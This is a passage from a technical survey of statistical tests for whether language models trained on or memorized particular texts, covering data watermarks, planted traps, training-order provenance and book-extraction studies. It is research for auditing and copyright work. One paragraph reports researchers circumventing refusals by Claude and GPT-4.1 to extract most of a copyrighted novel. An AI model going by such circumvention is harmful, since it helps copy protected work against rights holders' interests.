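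On the date-based WikiMIA benchmark, rescaling helped most when the auditor tolerated many errors. With GPT-NeoX-20B and a false discovery limit of 50%, rescaling raised the share of members found from 52% to 86%. With a limit of 10%, the rescaled method found less than 6% of members in all nine combinations of model and score.

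## Random marks and random ordering that make training detectable

Tests on ordinary text need comparison texts that match the suspect ones, and an auditor can never fully prove that they match. An owner can avoid this problem by randomizing something about the text before the developer collects it, and keeping a record of the result.

Suppose a publisher makes a list of 1,000 random strings of characters, draws one at random and adds it to its web pages. If a developer trains a model without those pages, the draw cannot affect the model. The published string is then equally likely to have any rank when the publisher orders all 1,000 strings by the model's loss. If four of the 999 unused strings have a lower loss than the published one, the rank p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. The random draw makes the strings exchangeable, so the publisher doesn't have to argue that they are.

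Zhang and colleagues, who proved that such a test is valid, advise using random-looking text that only a web crawler is likely to read, because a model could learn the string from other pages if people quoted it. Unused strings take almost no effort to make, so the owner can have far more comparisons than an auditor who has to find unused books.

### Planted sequences

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets, and dictionary publishers invented words, to catch anyone who copied their work. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They put a different machine-written trap in each of 6,000 public-domain books, and in another 1,500 they repeated a passage from the book itself. The traps were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long, and each machine-written one appeared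 between 1 and 1,000 times in its book. The model's developers trained it on the books twice. For comparison, the researchers generated more traps in the same way and kept them out of the training data.

Two existing tests were barely able to identify which unmarked books were in the training data. Short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times were undetectable. Detection of 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times reached an AUC of 0.748. Among these, the AUC was about 0.65 for the most predictable traps and 0.8 for the least predictable.

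With an AUC of 0.748, a planted trap has an average rank p-value of about 0.25, so one trap is not enough evidence for an accusation. If the scores follow a bell curve, combining ten traps from ten different books would typically give a p-value of about 0.001. Repeating a 100-token trap a thousand times adds 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of a book in the experiment. A novelist could hardly accept that, but a news site could spread the copies over its archive or hide them from human readers.

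Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied two kinds of mark for owners with many documents. One is a random sequence of characters, and the other replaces some letters with Unicode lookalikes. A mark becomes harder to detect as the training set grows, but it stays detectable if the model grows as well. They also tested for cryptographic hashes already present in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and reliably detected those that occurred at least 90 times.

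Ninety is far fewer than 1,000, perhaps because BLOOM has more than 100 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM. But hashes are also less predictable than machine-written sentences, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

An owner who doesn't want gibberish in the text can randomize the wording instead. Suppose a newspaper writes two versions of each of 200 articles, tosses a coin to decide which to publish, and keeps the other private. It then checks which version of each article a model assigns higher probability. If the developer never trained on the articles, this should be the published version about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 7. If it is the published version 120 times, the p-value is about 0.003. Because the coin decides which version is published, the test is unbiased even though one version of an article may be much better written than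 the other.

Rephrased articles are easier to read than traps, but they are also easier to quote. If other websites copy sentences from the published versions and the developer trains on those websites, the test would give the same result as if the developer had trained on the newspaper.

### The Gumbel-max watermark

A watermark spreads the random mark over a whole text by using a secret key to influence the choice of each token. The holder of the key can later test for the pattern. Companies use watermarks mainly to recognize their own models' output. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google watermarks text from Gemini and that Anthropic has begun to do the same with new Claude models. A model trained on watermarked text may pick up the pattern, so testing its output for the watermark can also reveal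 that training.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed the Gumbel-max watermark, which OpenAI implemented internally. At each position $t$, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number $U_{t,w}$ between 0 and 1 for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. To anyone without the key, these numbers look like independent random draws. If $P_{t,w}$ is the model's probability for token $w$, the software chooses

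$$w_t=\arg\max_w\, U_{t,w}^{1/P_{t,w}}.$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. The first token scores $0.5^{1/0.7}=0.37$ and the second scores $0.9^{1/0.3}=0.70$, so the software writes the second.

This rule leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys. The token with the largest $U^{1/P}$ is also the one with the smallest $-\log U/P$. If $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $-\log U/P$ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $P$. If two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the event for the first token happens sooner 70% of the time, so the rule picks that token with probability 0.7.

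To test a text, a verifier recomputes the number $U_t$ that the key assigns to each token in it. The verifier needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. If the writer did not use the key, the choice of token is independent of the key's numbers. Picking one of several uniform numbers without looking at them gives a uniform number, so $U_t$ is uniform whatever the text is. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) gives this proof.

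The watermark favors tokens with large numbers, so Aaronson proposed adding up $-\log(1-U_t)$, which grows as $U_t$ approaches 1. Under the null,

$$P\big(-\log(1-U_t)>x\big)=P\big(U_t>1-e^{-x}\big)=e^{-x}.$$

This is the exponential distribution with mean and variance 1. The sum of $n$ independent such variables follows the Gamma$(n,1)$ distribution, with mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt n$. For a text of 400 tokens, the mean is 400 and the standard deviation is 20. A total of 440 gives a p-value of 0.025, and a total of 480 gives about 0.00008.

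The test's power depends on how unpredictable the model's next tokens are. If only one next token is possible, the software writes it whatever the key is, so the token contains no signal. If two tokens are equally likely, the software picks the one with the larger number, and the average score is 1.5 instead of 1. A watermarked text of 400 tokens, each picked from two equally likely options, has an expected total of 600, ten standard deviations above the null mean. If only 40 of the 400 tokens are picked this way and the rest are certain, the expected total is 420, only one standard deviation above.

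### Green tokens and red tokens

The red-green list is a simpler watermark. At each position, the key randomly divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software favors green tokens. The verifier then counts the green tokens in the text. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones. A count of 120 gives a p-value of about 0.003, by the same calculation as for the 200 newspaper articles.

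This watermark changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text worse. For example, if the best word is red, the model may choose a weaker green one. A stronger preference for green makes the watermark easier to detect, so the developer has to trade text quality against detection power.

### Finding the most powerful test

*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025) studies how best to score tokens to detect a watermark. The framework starts with a pivot, which is calculated from a token and the key and has a null distribution that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. For Gumbel-max the pivot is $U_t$, and for the red-green list it is whether the token is green. The verifier adds up a score $h(U_t)$ over all tokens and compares the total with a threshold. Because the null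 distribution is known, the verifier can control the type I error for any choice of $h$.

The type II error, the chance of missing a watermark, does depend on the model's unknown probabilities. For long texts it shrinks roughly like $e^{-nR}$, where a larger $R$ means a more efficient score. Li and colleagues assume that no token has a probability above $1-\Delta$ and calculate $R$ for the least favorable probabilities that this allows. They then choose the score that makes this worst-case $R$ as large as possible, which is called a minimax solution. For $\Delta\le 1/2$, the optimal score is

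$$h(U)=\log\Big(U^{\Delta/(1-\Delta)}+U^{(1-\Delta)/\Delta}\Big).$$

For $\Delta=1/2$, the worst case is an even choice between two tokens, and the optimal score becomes $\log(2U)$. A token with $U=0.01$ then scores −3.9, because a watermarked model would rarely choose it. Aaronson's score for the same token is 0.01, so the token hardly counts as evidence against the watermark. Here $R$ is 0.31 for the optimal score and 0.13 for Aaronson's, so a test using Aaronson's score needs about 2.3 times as many tokens to achieve the same small type II error in long texts.

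The verifier has to choose $\Delta$ without knowing the model's probabilities. Ma avoids choosing a single value by averaging over many possible alternatives. The resulting evidence multiplies from token to token, like the gambler's score used to monitor failure rates, so the verifier can stop at any point without raising the type I error. In simulations, the type II error of Ma's method was at most 0.8 percentage points above that of the best rule tested. But on text from two real models, the leading existing score generally had a higher AUC than Ma's.

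### Repeated phrases and the null distribution

The null distribution is exact only if the key produces fresh numbers at every position. The software computes the numbers from the last few tokens, so a repeated phrase gets the same numbers each time. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of repeated phrases from literature, such as Mark Antony's refrain in *Julius Caesar* that "Brutus is an honourable man".

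If a 400-token text had only 100 different scores, each appearing four times, the standard deviation of the total would be 40 instead of 20. A total of 440 would then be only one standard deviation above the mean, and an ordinary Gumbel-max test would raise too many false alarms. Cai, Li and colleagues prove that when their framework yields an optimal rule for Gumbel-max, that rule counts each repeated value only once.

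With repeats removed, the theory agrees well with real text. Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, scored 12,000 human documents under three keys and found no robust departure from the exact null distribution. But Ye also shows that a small error in the null distribution can invalidate an estimate of the share of watermarked text among 100,000 documents, even if the same error is harmless with 2,000.

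### Watermarks that pass from one model to another

*A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (Cai, Li and Zhang, 2025) uses watermarks to test whether one language model was trained on another's output. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid using ChatGPT's answers to develop competing models. Linjun Zhang, the third author, also wrote the *IMS Bulletin* essay.

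The setup has three parties. The victim owns a watermarked model. The suspect owns another model and may have trained it on the victim's output, but doesn't know the watermark key. The detector is a trusted third party who gets the key from the victim and text from the suspect's model. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect's tokens are independent of the key.

Under "complete inheritance", the suspect's model follows the victim's watermarking rule exactly, so the test is the same as for ordinary watermarked text. Under "partial inheritance", the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens, for given values of the key, can differ by at most $1-\theta$. In the version of the red-green list that Cai, Li and Zhang study, the victim's model writes only green tokens, so the suspect's model must write a green token with probability at least $\theta$.

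For a text of $n$ tokens with a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on the green list, the threshold at significance level $\alpha$ is

$$n\gamma+z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for $\alpha=0.05$. With 200 tokens and $\gamma=0.5$, the detector rejects the null at 112 or more green tokens. If the suspect's model writes 80% green tokens, the expected count is 160 and the test almost never misses. At 55%, the expected count is 110 and the test detects the watermark only about 40% of the time. With 2,000 tokens, the power at 55% rises above 99%.

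The detector can instead minimize the sum of the two error probabilities. For $\theta=0.8$, the threshold then rises to 133 green tokens out of 200. Unlike a threshold set at a fixed significance level, this one treats a false accusation as no worse than a missed detection and requires knowing $\theta$.

The optimal score for Gumbel-max also changes under partial inheritance. With $\Delta=1/2$ and $\theta=0.8$, it becomes $\log(0.4+1.2U)$. A token with $U=0.01$ now scores −0.9 instead of −3.9, because a model that has only partly learned the watermark will sometimes choose such a token. Cai, Li and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions on $\Delta$ and the vocabulary size $m$, no test can improve the worst-case error rate in long texts by more than order $1/m$, which is tiny for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

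Their simulations used a 1,000-token vocabulary and 5,000 repetitions. The type I error was close to the intended 5%, and the new score missed fewer watermarks than Aaronson's. For the red-green list with $\theta=0.8$ and half the vocabulary green, their formula gives a type II error of about 10% after 20 tokens and below 0.1% after 50.

They also tested this with real models by fine-tuning GPT-2, an older and smaller model, on 1,500 sentences that OPT-1.3B had generated with the Gumbel-max watermark. They generated 1,000 tokens from GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The type I error was again about 5%, and the new score had a much lower type II error than Aaronson's. The result held even though the two models split words into tokens differently.

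The experiment doesn't show how much of a watermark survives when a developer mixes the victim's output into a much larger training set. The theory for Gumbel-max assumes that $\theta$ is above one half, so the suspect's model must choose the same token as the victim's watermarking rule more than half the time for any values of the key. Cai, Li and Zhang acknowledge that partial inheritance may not capture how real models behave. This uncertainty affects the test's power but not its type I error. But with 100 repetitions, the experiment can only roughly confirm an error rate of 5%, and it can't check the much lower rates that an accusation might require.

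### What the impossibility theorem covers

Cai, Li and Zhang also prove that detection without a watermark is impossible when the detector sees only text from the suspect's model, the victim trained on independent draws from a distribution $\mathbf P$, and a model's output follows its training distribution more closely as the training data grow.

With enough data, the victim's model produces text that follows $\mathbf P$. A suspect who trains on this text therefore also ends up with a model that follows $\mathbf P$. But so does a suspect who trains on fresh text from $\mathbf P$ without using the victim's model. For any test,

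$$\text{type I error}+\text{type II error}\ge 1-\text{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two output distributions give to any event. As this distance approaches zero, the sum of the errors approaches 1. A detector could do as well by ignoring the text and accusing 5% of suspects at random, with a type I error of 5% and a type II error of 95%.

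The theorem rules out detecting training without a watermark only in an idealized setting. It assumes that the innocent suspect's data have the same distribution as the victim's, whereas real companies collect different data. It also describes a limit in which models reproduce the overall distribution and retain no trace of particular documents, whereas real models memorize some of their training data. An auditor who has the suspected text and the model's token probabilities can look for signs of this memorization, so the successful tests on held-out parts of the Pile do not contradict the theorem.

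The argument does explain why a resemblance between two models is weak evidence that one was trained on the other's output. If a rival's chatbot says it is ChatGPT, its developer may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers. But the chatbot could also have learned to say this from public web pages, which often mention ChatGPT alongside the words "language model".

### Watermarking a dataset before publication

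A publisher's human-written text has no watermark for a model trained on it to inherit. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with TRACE, a method for detecting whether a model was fine-tuned on a dataset. The dataset's owner has a language model rewrite it with a watermark, then publishes the rewritten version. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the dataset's questions and checks the answers for the watermark. This test requires no access to token probabilities.

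TRACE uses SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark. The key gives every candidate token several random scores of 0 or 1, and the software runs a knockout tournament in which candidates with higher scores tend to advance. Under the null, the average score of the tokens in the suspect's answers is one half. TRACE keeps only the positions where an auxiliary model finds the next token hard to predict, since the watermark affects those most. If $\bar g$ is the average score of the $N$ tokens it keeps, the test statistic is

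$$Z=\Big(\bar g-\tfrac12\Big)\sqrt{4\,d_{\text{eff}}\,N},$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of scores per token. With 40,000 tokens and $d_{\text{eff}}=20$, an average of 0.502 gives $Z=3.6$ and a p-value of about 0.0002.

The researchers fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on each of four question-and-answer datasets. The twelve p-values ranged from $2\times10^{-172}$ to 0.05, and ten were below $10^{-7}$. After they trained one model further on 2.94 million unmarked examples, its p-value rose from $2\times10^{-94}$ to $3\times10^{-36}$, so training on the marked data was still detectable. When they fine-tuned a model on two datasets with different keys, each key detected only its own dataset.

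The p-values may be less exact than the formula suggests. Models that had not trained on the rewritten data gave twelve p-values, all at least 0.10, so there were no false alarms at the 5% level. But six were 0.98 or higher, which would happen less than once in a million trials if the p-values were uniform. For one dataset, all three models had p-values close to 1. Perhaps they used similar phrases that by chance had low scores under that key. With another key, the same phrases could have high scores and cause a false alarm.

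The owner could solve this by scoring the suspect's answers to the original questions with the real key and 999 unused keys, then computing a p-value from the real key's rank. If the suspect never trained on the dataset, its answers don't depend on which key the owner drew, so the p-value would be valid even if phrases repeat or tokens are dependent in other ways. The smallest possible p-value would be 0.001.

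For datasets without full-length answers, TRACE prompts the suspect model with watermarked text and asks it to continue, which gave p-values between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. But even a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked data could repeat watermarked phrases from the prompt, and the reported check for false positives covered only the question-and-answer datasets. Fresh keys wouldn't solve this problem, because the prompt depends on the real key.

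Rewriting also changes what the owner publishes. The rewritten answers scored between 0.85 and 0.91 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Such changes may be acceptable for practice questions, but few novelists would publish a machine's paraphrase of their work.

### The random order of training data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is already random and no mark needs to be added. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this order to test whether one model derives from another. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript page on which traces of erased writing remain visible. Language models similarly retain traces of earlier training data, but the traces of later data are stronger.

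Suppose Alice trains a model, keeps a record of the order of her data, and suspects that Bob fine-tuned it without permission. She calculates how probable Bob's model finds each of her training examples and measures the correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in her training run. If Bob trained his model independently, her shuffle cannot have affected it, so any correlation comes from chance. With $n$ examples and a rank correlation of $\rho$, the test statistic is

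$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.01 is useless for judging a single example, but with 100,000 examples it gives $t=3.2$ and a p-value of 0.0008. The ordering test of Oren and colleagues also relies on shuffling, but it concerns the order of items within a published file rather than the order of a whole training run.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. Its developers reported training it on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, but the test indicated, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$, that they had used the original.

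Alice can also test text Bob has published, without querying his model. One method counts how many short phrases in the text match each part of her training data. For an unmodified Pythia model, this method needed 1.28 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.025. A second method needs only a few hundred tokens, but Alice has to retrain the last part of her model several times on reshuffled data. On 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its median p-value was 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06.

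These tests help model developers more than authors, because the developer decides the order of the training data and keeps the record. They show that a model derives from a particular training run, not that the run included a particular book. An author could use them if Alice had disclosed that her data included the book, because evidence that Bob built on Alice's model would then also show that his model derives from one trained on the book.

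### The price of planning ahead

Marks can fail even when a developer trains on the marked text. They usually have to appear many times before a model learns them, but developers often remove duplicates and odd-looking text to improve data quality. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes planting a mark alongside slightly different versions of it instead of exact copies.

Some marks also make the data less useful to legitimate users. Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on medical answers containing Unicode lookalikes, and the similarity of its answers to the reference answers fell from 0.62 to 0.37. With data rewritten by TRACE, the similarity stayed at 0.62. But on the same medical data, TRACE reduced another model's word overlap with the reference answers from 0.30 to 0.17.

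The owner must also be able to prove that the string was drawn before publication. Someone who tests 1,000 strings on a model, picks the one the model predicts best and then claims to have published it will always get a p-value of 0.001. An owner can rule this out by depositing the full list and the chosen string with a third party before publication. The unused strings must stay private, because a developer who trained on them would spoil the comparison.

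These methods can't detect training on a text that a developer collected before the owner marked it. A publisher can add a mark to a new edition of an old book, but the test then detects only training on the new edition.

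## How likely a model is to reproduce a protected text

A hidden mark can reveal that a developer trained on a newspaper's articles even if the model would never repeat a sentence from them. We therefore need to distinguish membership, which is a text's presence in the training data, from memorization and extractability. A model has memorized a text if training made the text's exact wording far more probable than that of comparable text outside the training data. A memorized text is extractable if somebody can get the model to output it in a realistic number of attempts.

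Models memorize only a small part of their training data, and much of what they memorize is too improbable to appear in practice. Failing to extract a passage is therefore not evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that "memorization" is technical shorthand and doesn't mean that models remember as people do. Whether memorizing a text makes the model a legal copy of it is a separate question.

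### The probability of a 50-token passage

A passage's extraction probability, $p_z$, is its likelihood as the continuation of a prompt, usually the 50 tokens just before it. It is the product of the model's probabilities for each token in the passage, which is typically also 50 tokens long. An auditor can compute $p_z$ without generating any text, but its value depends on the sampling rule. Most of the studies below sample only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a passage that needs any other token has a probability of zero.

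If the tokens in a 50-token passage have a geometric mean probability of 0.99, the model outputs the passage in $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, of attempts. At 0.9 the figure is about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion. One token with a probability of 0.01 limits the probability of the whole passage to 1%, even if the other 49 tokens each have a probability of 1.

A user who makes $n$ independent attempts has a $1-(1-p_z)^n$ chance of extracting a passage at least once, so a passage with an extraction probability of 0.5% has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. For a 95% chance, the user would need 580 attempts, compared with four for the passage with a probability of 60%. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) proposed reporting extraction as a number of attempts and a probability of success in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic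 extraction*. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to models that don't write from left to right.

### Why a single output misleads

Researchers used to generate one continuation by always taking the most probable token, and counted a passage as extractable only if this "greedy" output matched it exactly. Suppose the correct token at one step has a probability of 0.45, a wrong one has 0.5, and every other correct token in the passage has a probability of 1. Greedy generation never produces the passage, but sampling produces it 45% of the time.

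In an example from Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, the greedy output of a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters matched the training text for 36 tokens, then diverged from it because the correct next token was only the second most probable. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

They also tested 10,000 Enron emails that are part of Pythia's training data. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of them, while sampling could extract about 9% given enough attempts. But the greedy test can also exaggerate what a casual user would see. If an email counts as extracted only when the user has at least an even chance of reproducing it, the rate reaches 1.3% only after about 17 attempts per email. The greedy test also ranked two models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling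 extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured extraction probabilities for 200 books and 14 models whose parameters are public. Lemley is a law professor who has represented AI companies in copyright cases. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated on file-sharing networks and that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular novels and books by authors who were suing Meta.

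For each book, they tested a 50-token passage starting about every ten characters, using the preceding 50 tokens as the prompt. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one passage whose extraction probability exceeded a threshold. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
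|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorized little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages with a probability of at least 0.1%, the study's minimum for counting a passage as extractable. An average like this is almost no guide to a particular book, since the same model had memorized nearly all of *1984*. Models of similar size also differed: at the 0.1% threshold, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

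The results also depend on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Overlap between passages also raises coverage, because each character lies in many passages and counts as covered if any one of them is extractable enough.

High coverage doesn't mean that a user can obtain the whole book, since the prompts themselves come from it. The researchers therefore tested this separately for *Harry Potter*. Given the novel's first few words, and chapter headings along the way, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

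Exact matching misses copies with trivial changes, such as an extra space beside a dash. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of the versions it can find within five token edits of the original. Because the search can miss some versions, the total is a lower bound. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing an exact copy but at least a 72% chance of producing a close one. Llama 2 70B could reproduce 4,324 overlapping passages of that novel at least approximately, and exact matching would have missed 1,606 of them. On Wikipedia passages, allowing small edits raised the extraction rate of OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%, while the rate for articles written after its training stayed near zero.

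### Commercial chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue, and counted only nearly verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and the researchers recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After circumventing the refusals, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the novel from Claude and 4.0%, or about 3,200 words, from GPT-4.1.

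Most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models continued its opening correctly.

These percentages are the share of a book that a model reproduced. The researchers couldn't compute extraction probabilities because they didn't have the models' token probabilities. Most figures come from the single best run, with settings chosen separately for each model, so they show how much text a model could reproduce but not how often it would do so. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the models. Estimating a frequency would require fixing the settings in advance, repeating the run many times and counting the successes.

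How often a model copies text in ordinary use also depends on what people type. If a million users entered the prompt for a passage with an extraction probability of 0.1%, about 1,000 would see the passage, but if only ten users entered it, probably none would.

### Ruling out chance and common phrases

A model can complete "the United States of" correctly without having memorized any particular document, so researchers also test it on text it could not have memorized.

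Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues used 10,000 messages from a 2007 spam collection for this purpose. With 500,000 attempts per message, the Pythia model had a 90% chance of reproducing a given message for only 0.3% of the spam, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Some of the gap could come from differences between spam and office email.

In the study of 200 books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used two better controls. They tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could reproduce text in only four small areas of the book, all containing famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, that it had probably learned elsewhere. They also tested Llama models on novels published in 2025. In one of these novels, no passage other than the copyright notice and popular quotations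 had an extraction probability above one in a quadrillion, far below the 0.1% threshold.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. The test ranks a passage's extraction probability among those of similar passages outside the training data, which gives the same rank p-value that auditors use to test whether a text was in the training data. The researchers tried it on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles written later.

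When the model had to produce ten tokens, its greedy output matched 7.54% of the training passages. The test's false positive rate, measured on the later articles, was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A ten-token match is therefore weak evidence of memorization, and a 50-token match is much stronger. The later articles differ in age from the training articles, as in the flawed membership benchmarks. This could distort the comparison for short phrases, but it is less likely to explain an 18-fold gap in exact 50-token matches.

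Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues assess a book by comparing it with a later book by the same author. They set the threshold at the highest extraction probability in the later book, after removing quotations that the model could have seen elsewhere, such as the lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four pairs of books ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$.

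This comparison has no guaranteed error rate. If two books are equally long and equally predictable, the suspect book has an even chance of containing the passage with the highest probability, so one passage above the threshold means little. *Killer Instinct* had exactly one, and the researchers concluded that the model had memorized practically none of the book. In *The Da Vinci Code*, passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of the book, which chance can't plausibly explain. But removing high-scoring quotations lowers the threshold, so an auditor should decide what to remove before seeing the suspect book's results.

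Most of that memorized text would never appear in practice. For a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, a user would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts per second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word.

### Near access-freeness

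Developers may want a guarantee that a model won't copy, not just a measurement of how often it does. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed one called near access-freeness. It compares the model with a "safe" model that the developer trained without the protected work $C$. The strict version requires, for every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

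$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

Summing this inequality over all outputs that closely resemble the work shows that it also holds for the total probability of producing a close copy. If the safe model would produce a close copy with probability $10^{-21}$, then $k=20$ limits the real model's probability to about $10^{-15}$. With $k=60$ the limit is about 0.1%, and with $k=70$ it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The definition doesn't set an acceptable value of $k$.

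A looser version limits the average of $\log_2[p(y\mid x)/\text{safe}_C(y\mid x)]$ over the model's outputs, which allows much more copying. A model that copies the work in 10% of its answers, and otherwise behaves like the safe model, has an average of only about 6.5. To get a similar limit on copying, Vyas and colleagues must also assume that the logarithm is rarely far from its average.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be too expensive. Instead, the developer can split the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models is then safe. The developer can combine them by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and rescaling. Suppose that, for some prompt, the first model copies a novel with probability 0.5 and the second copies it with probability $10^{-21}$, and that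 both otherwise give the same ordinary answer. The smaller probabilities are $10^{-21}$ for the copy and 0.5 for the ordinary answer. After rescaling, the chance of copying is about $2\times10^{-21}$, twice the second model's probability, so $k=1$.

This fails if both halves of the data contain the text, as may happen with a much-quoted novel. To prevent this, the developer would have to find and group all the copies before splitting the data.

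The definition is also relative to the prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will repeat it too, so the condition holds. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what its user pastes into it. The test by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gives a similar result, because a model asked to repeat a pasted text does so equally well whether or not it was trained on that text.

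*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a more serious objection by proving that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users copy a work verbatim. One reason is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the safe model would give the next word of a novel a probability of one in 1,000. With $k=10$, the real model may give that word a probability of 1, because the limit allows it to be up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely. A user who repeatedly enters the text so far and asks for one more word could obtain the entire novel without any answer breaking the limit. The guarantee can also fail for a single prompt built from the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

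The paper's alternative compares the real model with a "clean room", where the same user works with a model whose developer had no access to the protected work. If the user would be unlikely to copy the work in the clean room, the real model must also keep the risk of copying low. A user who pastes in the work doesn't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting copy.

The paper proves that differential privacy can provide this protection. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one training item changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Differential privacy is stricter than near access-freeness in one respect, because it limits what the parameters can reveal as well as what the model outputs. But the proof requires each protected work to affect only one training item. With $\varepsilon=1$, one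 item can change the probabilities by a factor of at most about 2.7, but a novel that appears in 20 items could change them by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

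## What statistical evidence proves in a copyright dispute

A rights holder who sues an AI developer can make several claims, and each needs different evidence. Even a tiny p-value from a membership test supports only the first claim in this table.

| Claim | Statistical evidence that bears on it | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copied the work for training | Membership tests, planted marks, tests of whole collections | Whether the law allowed the copying |
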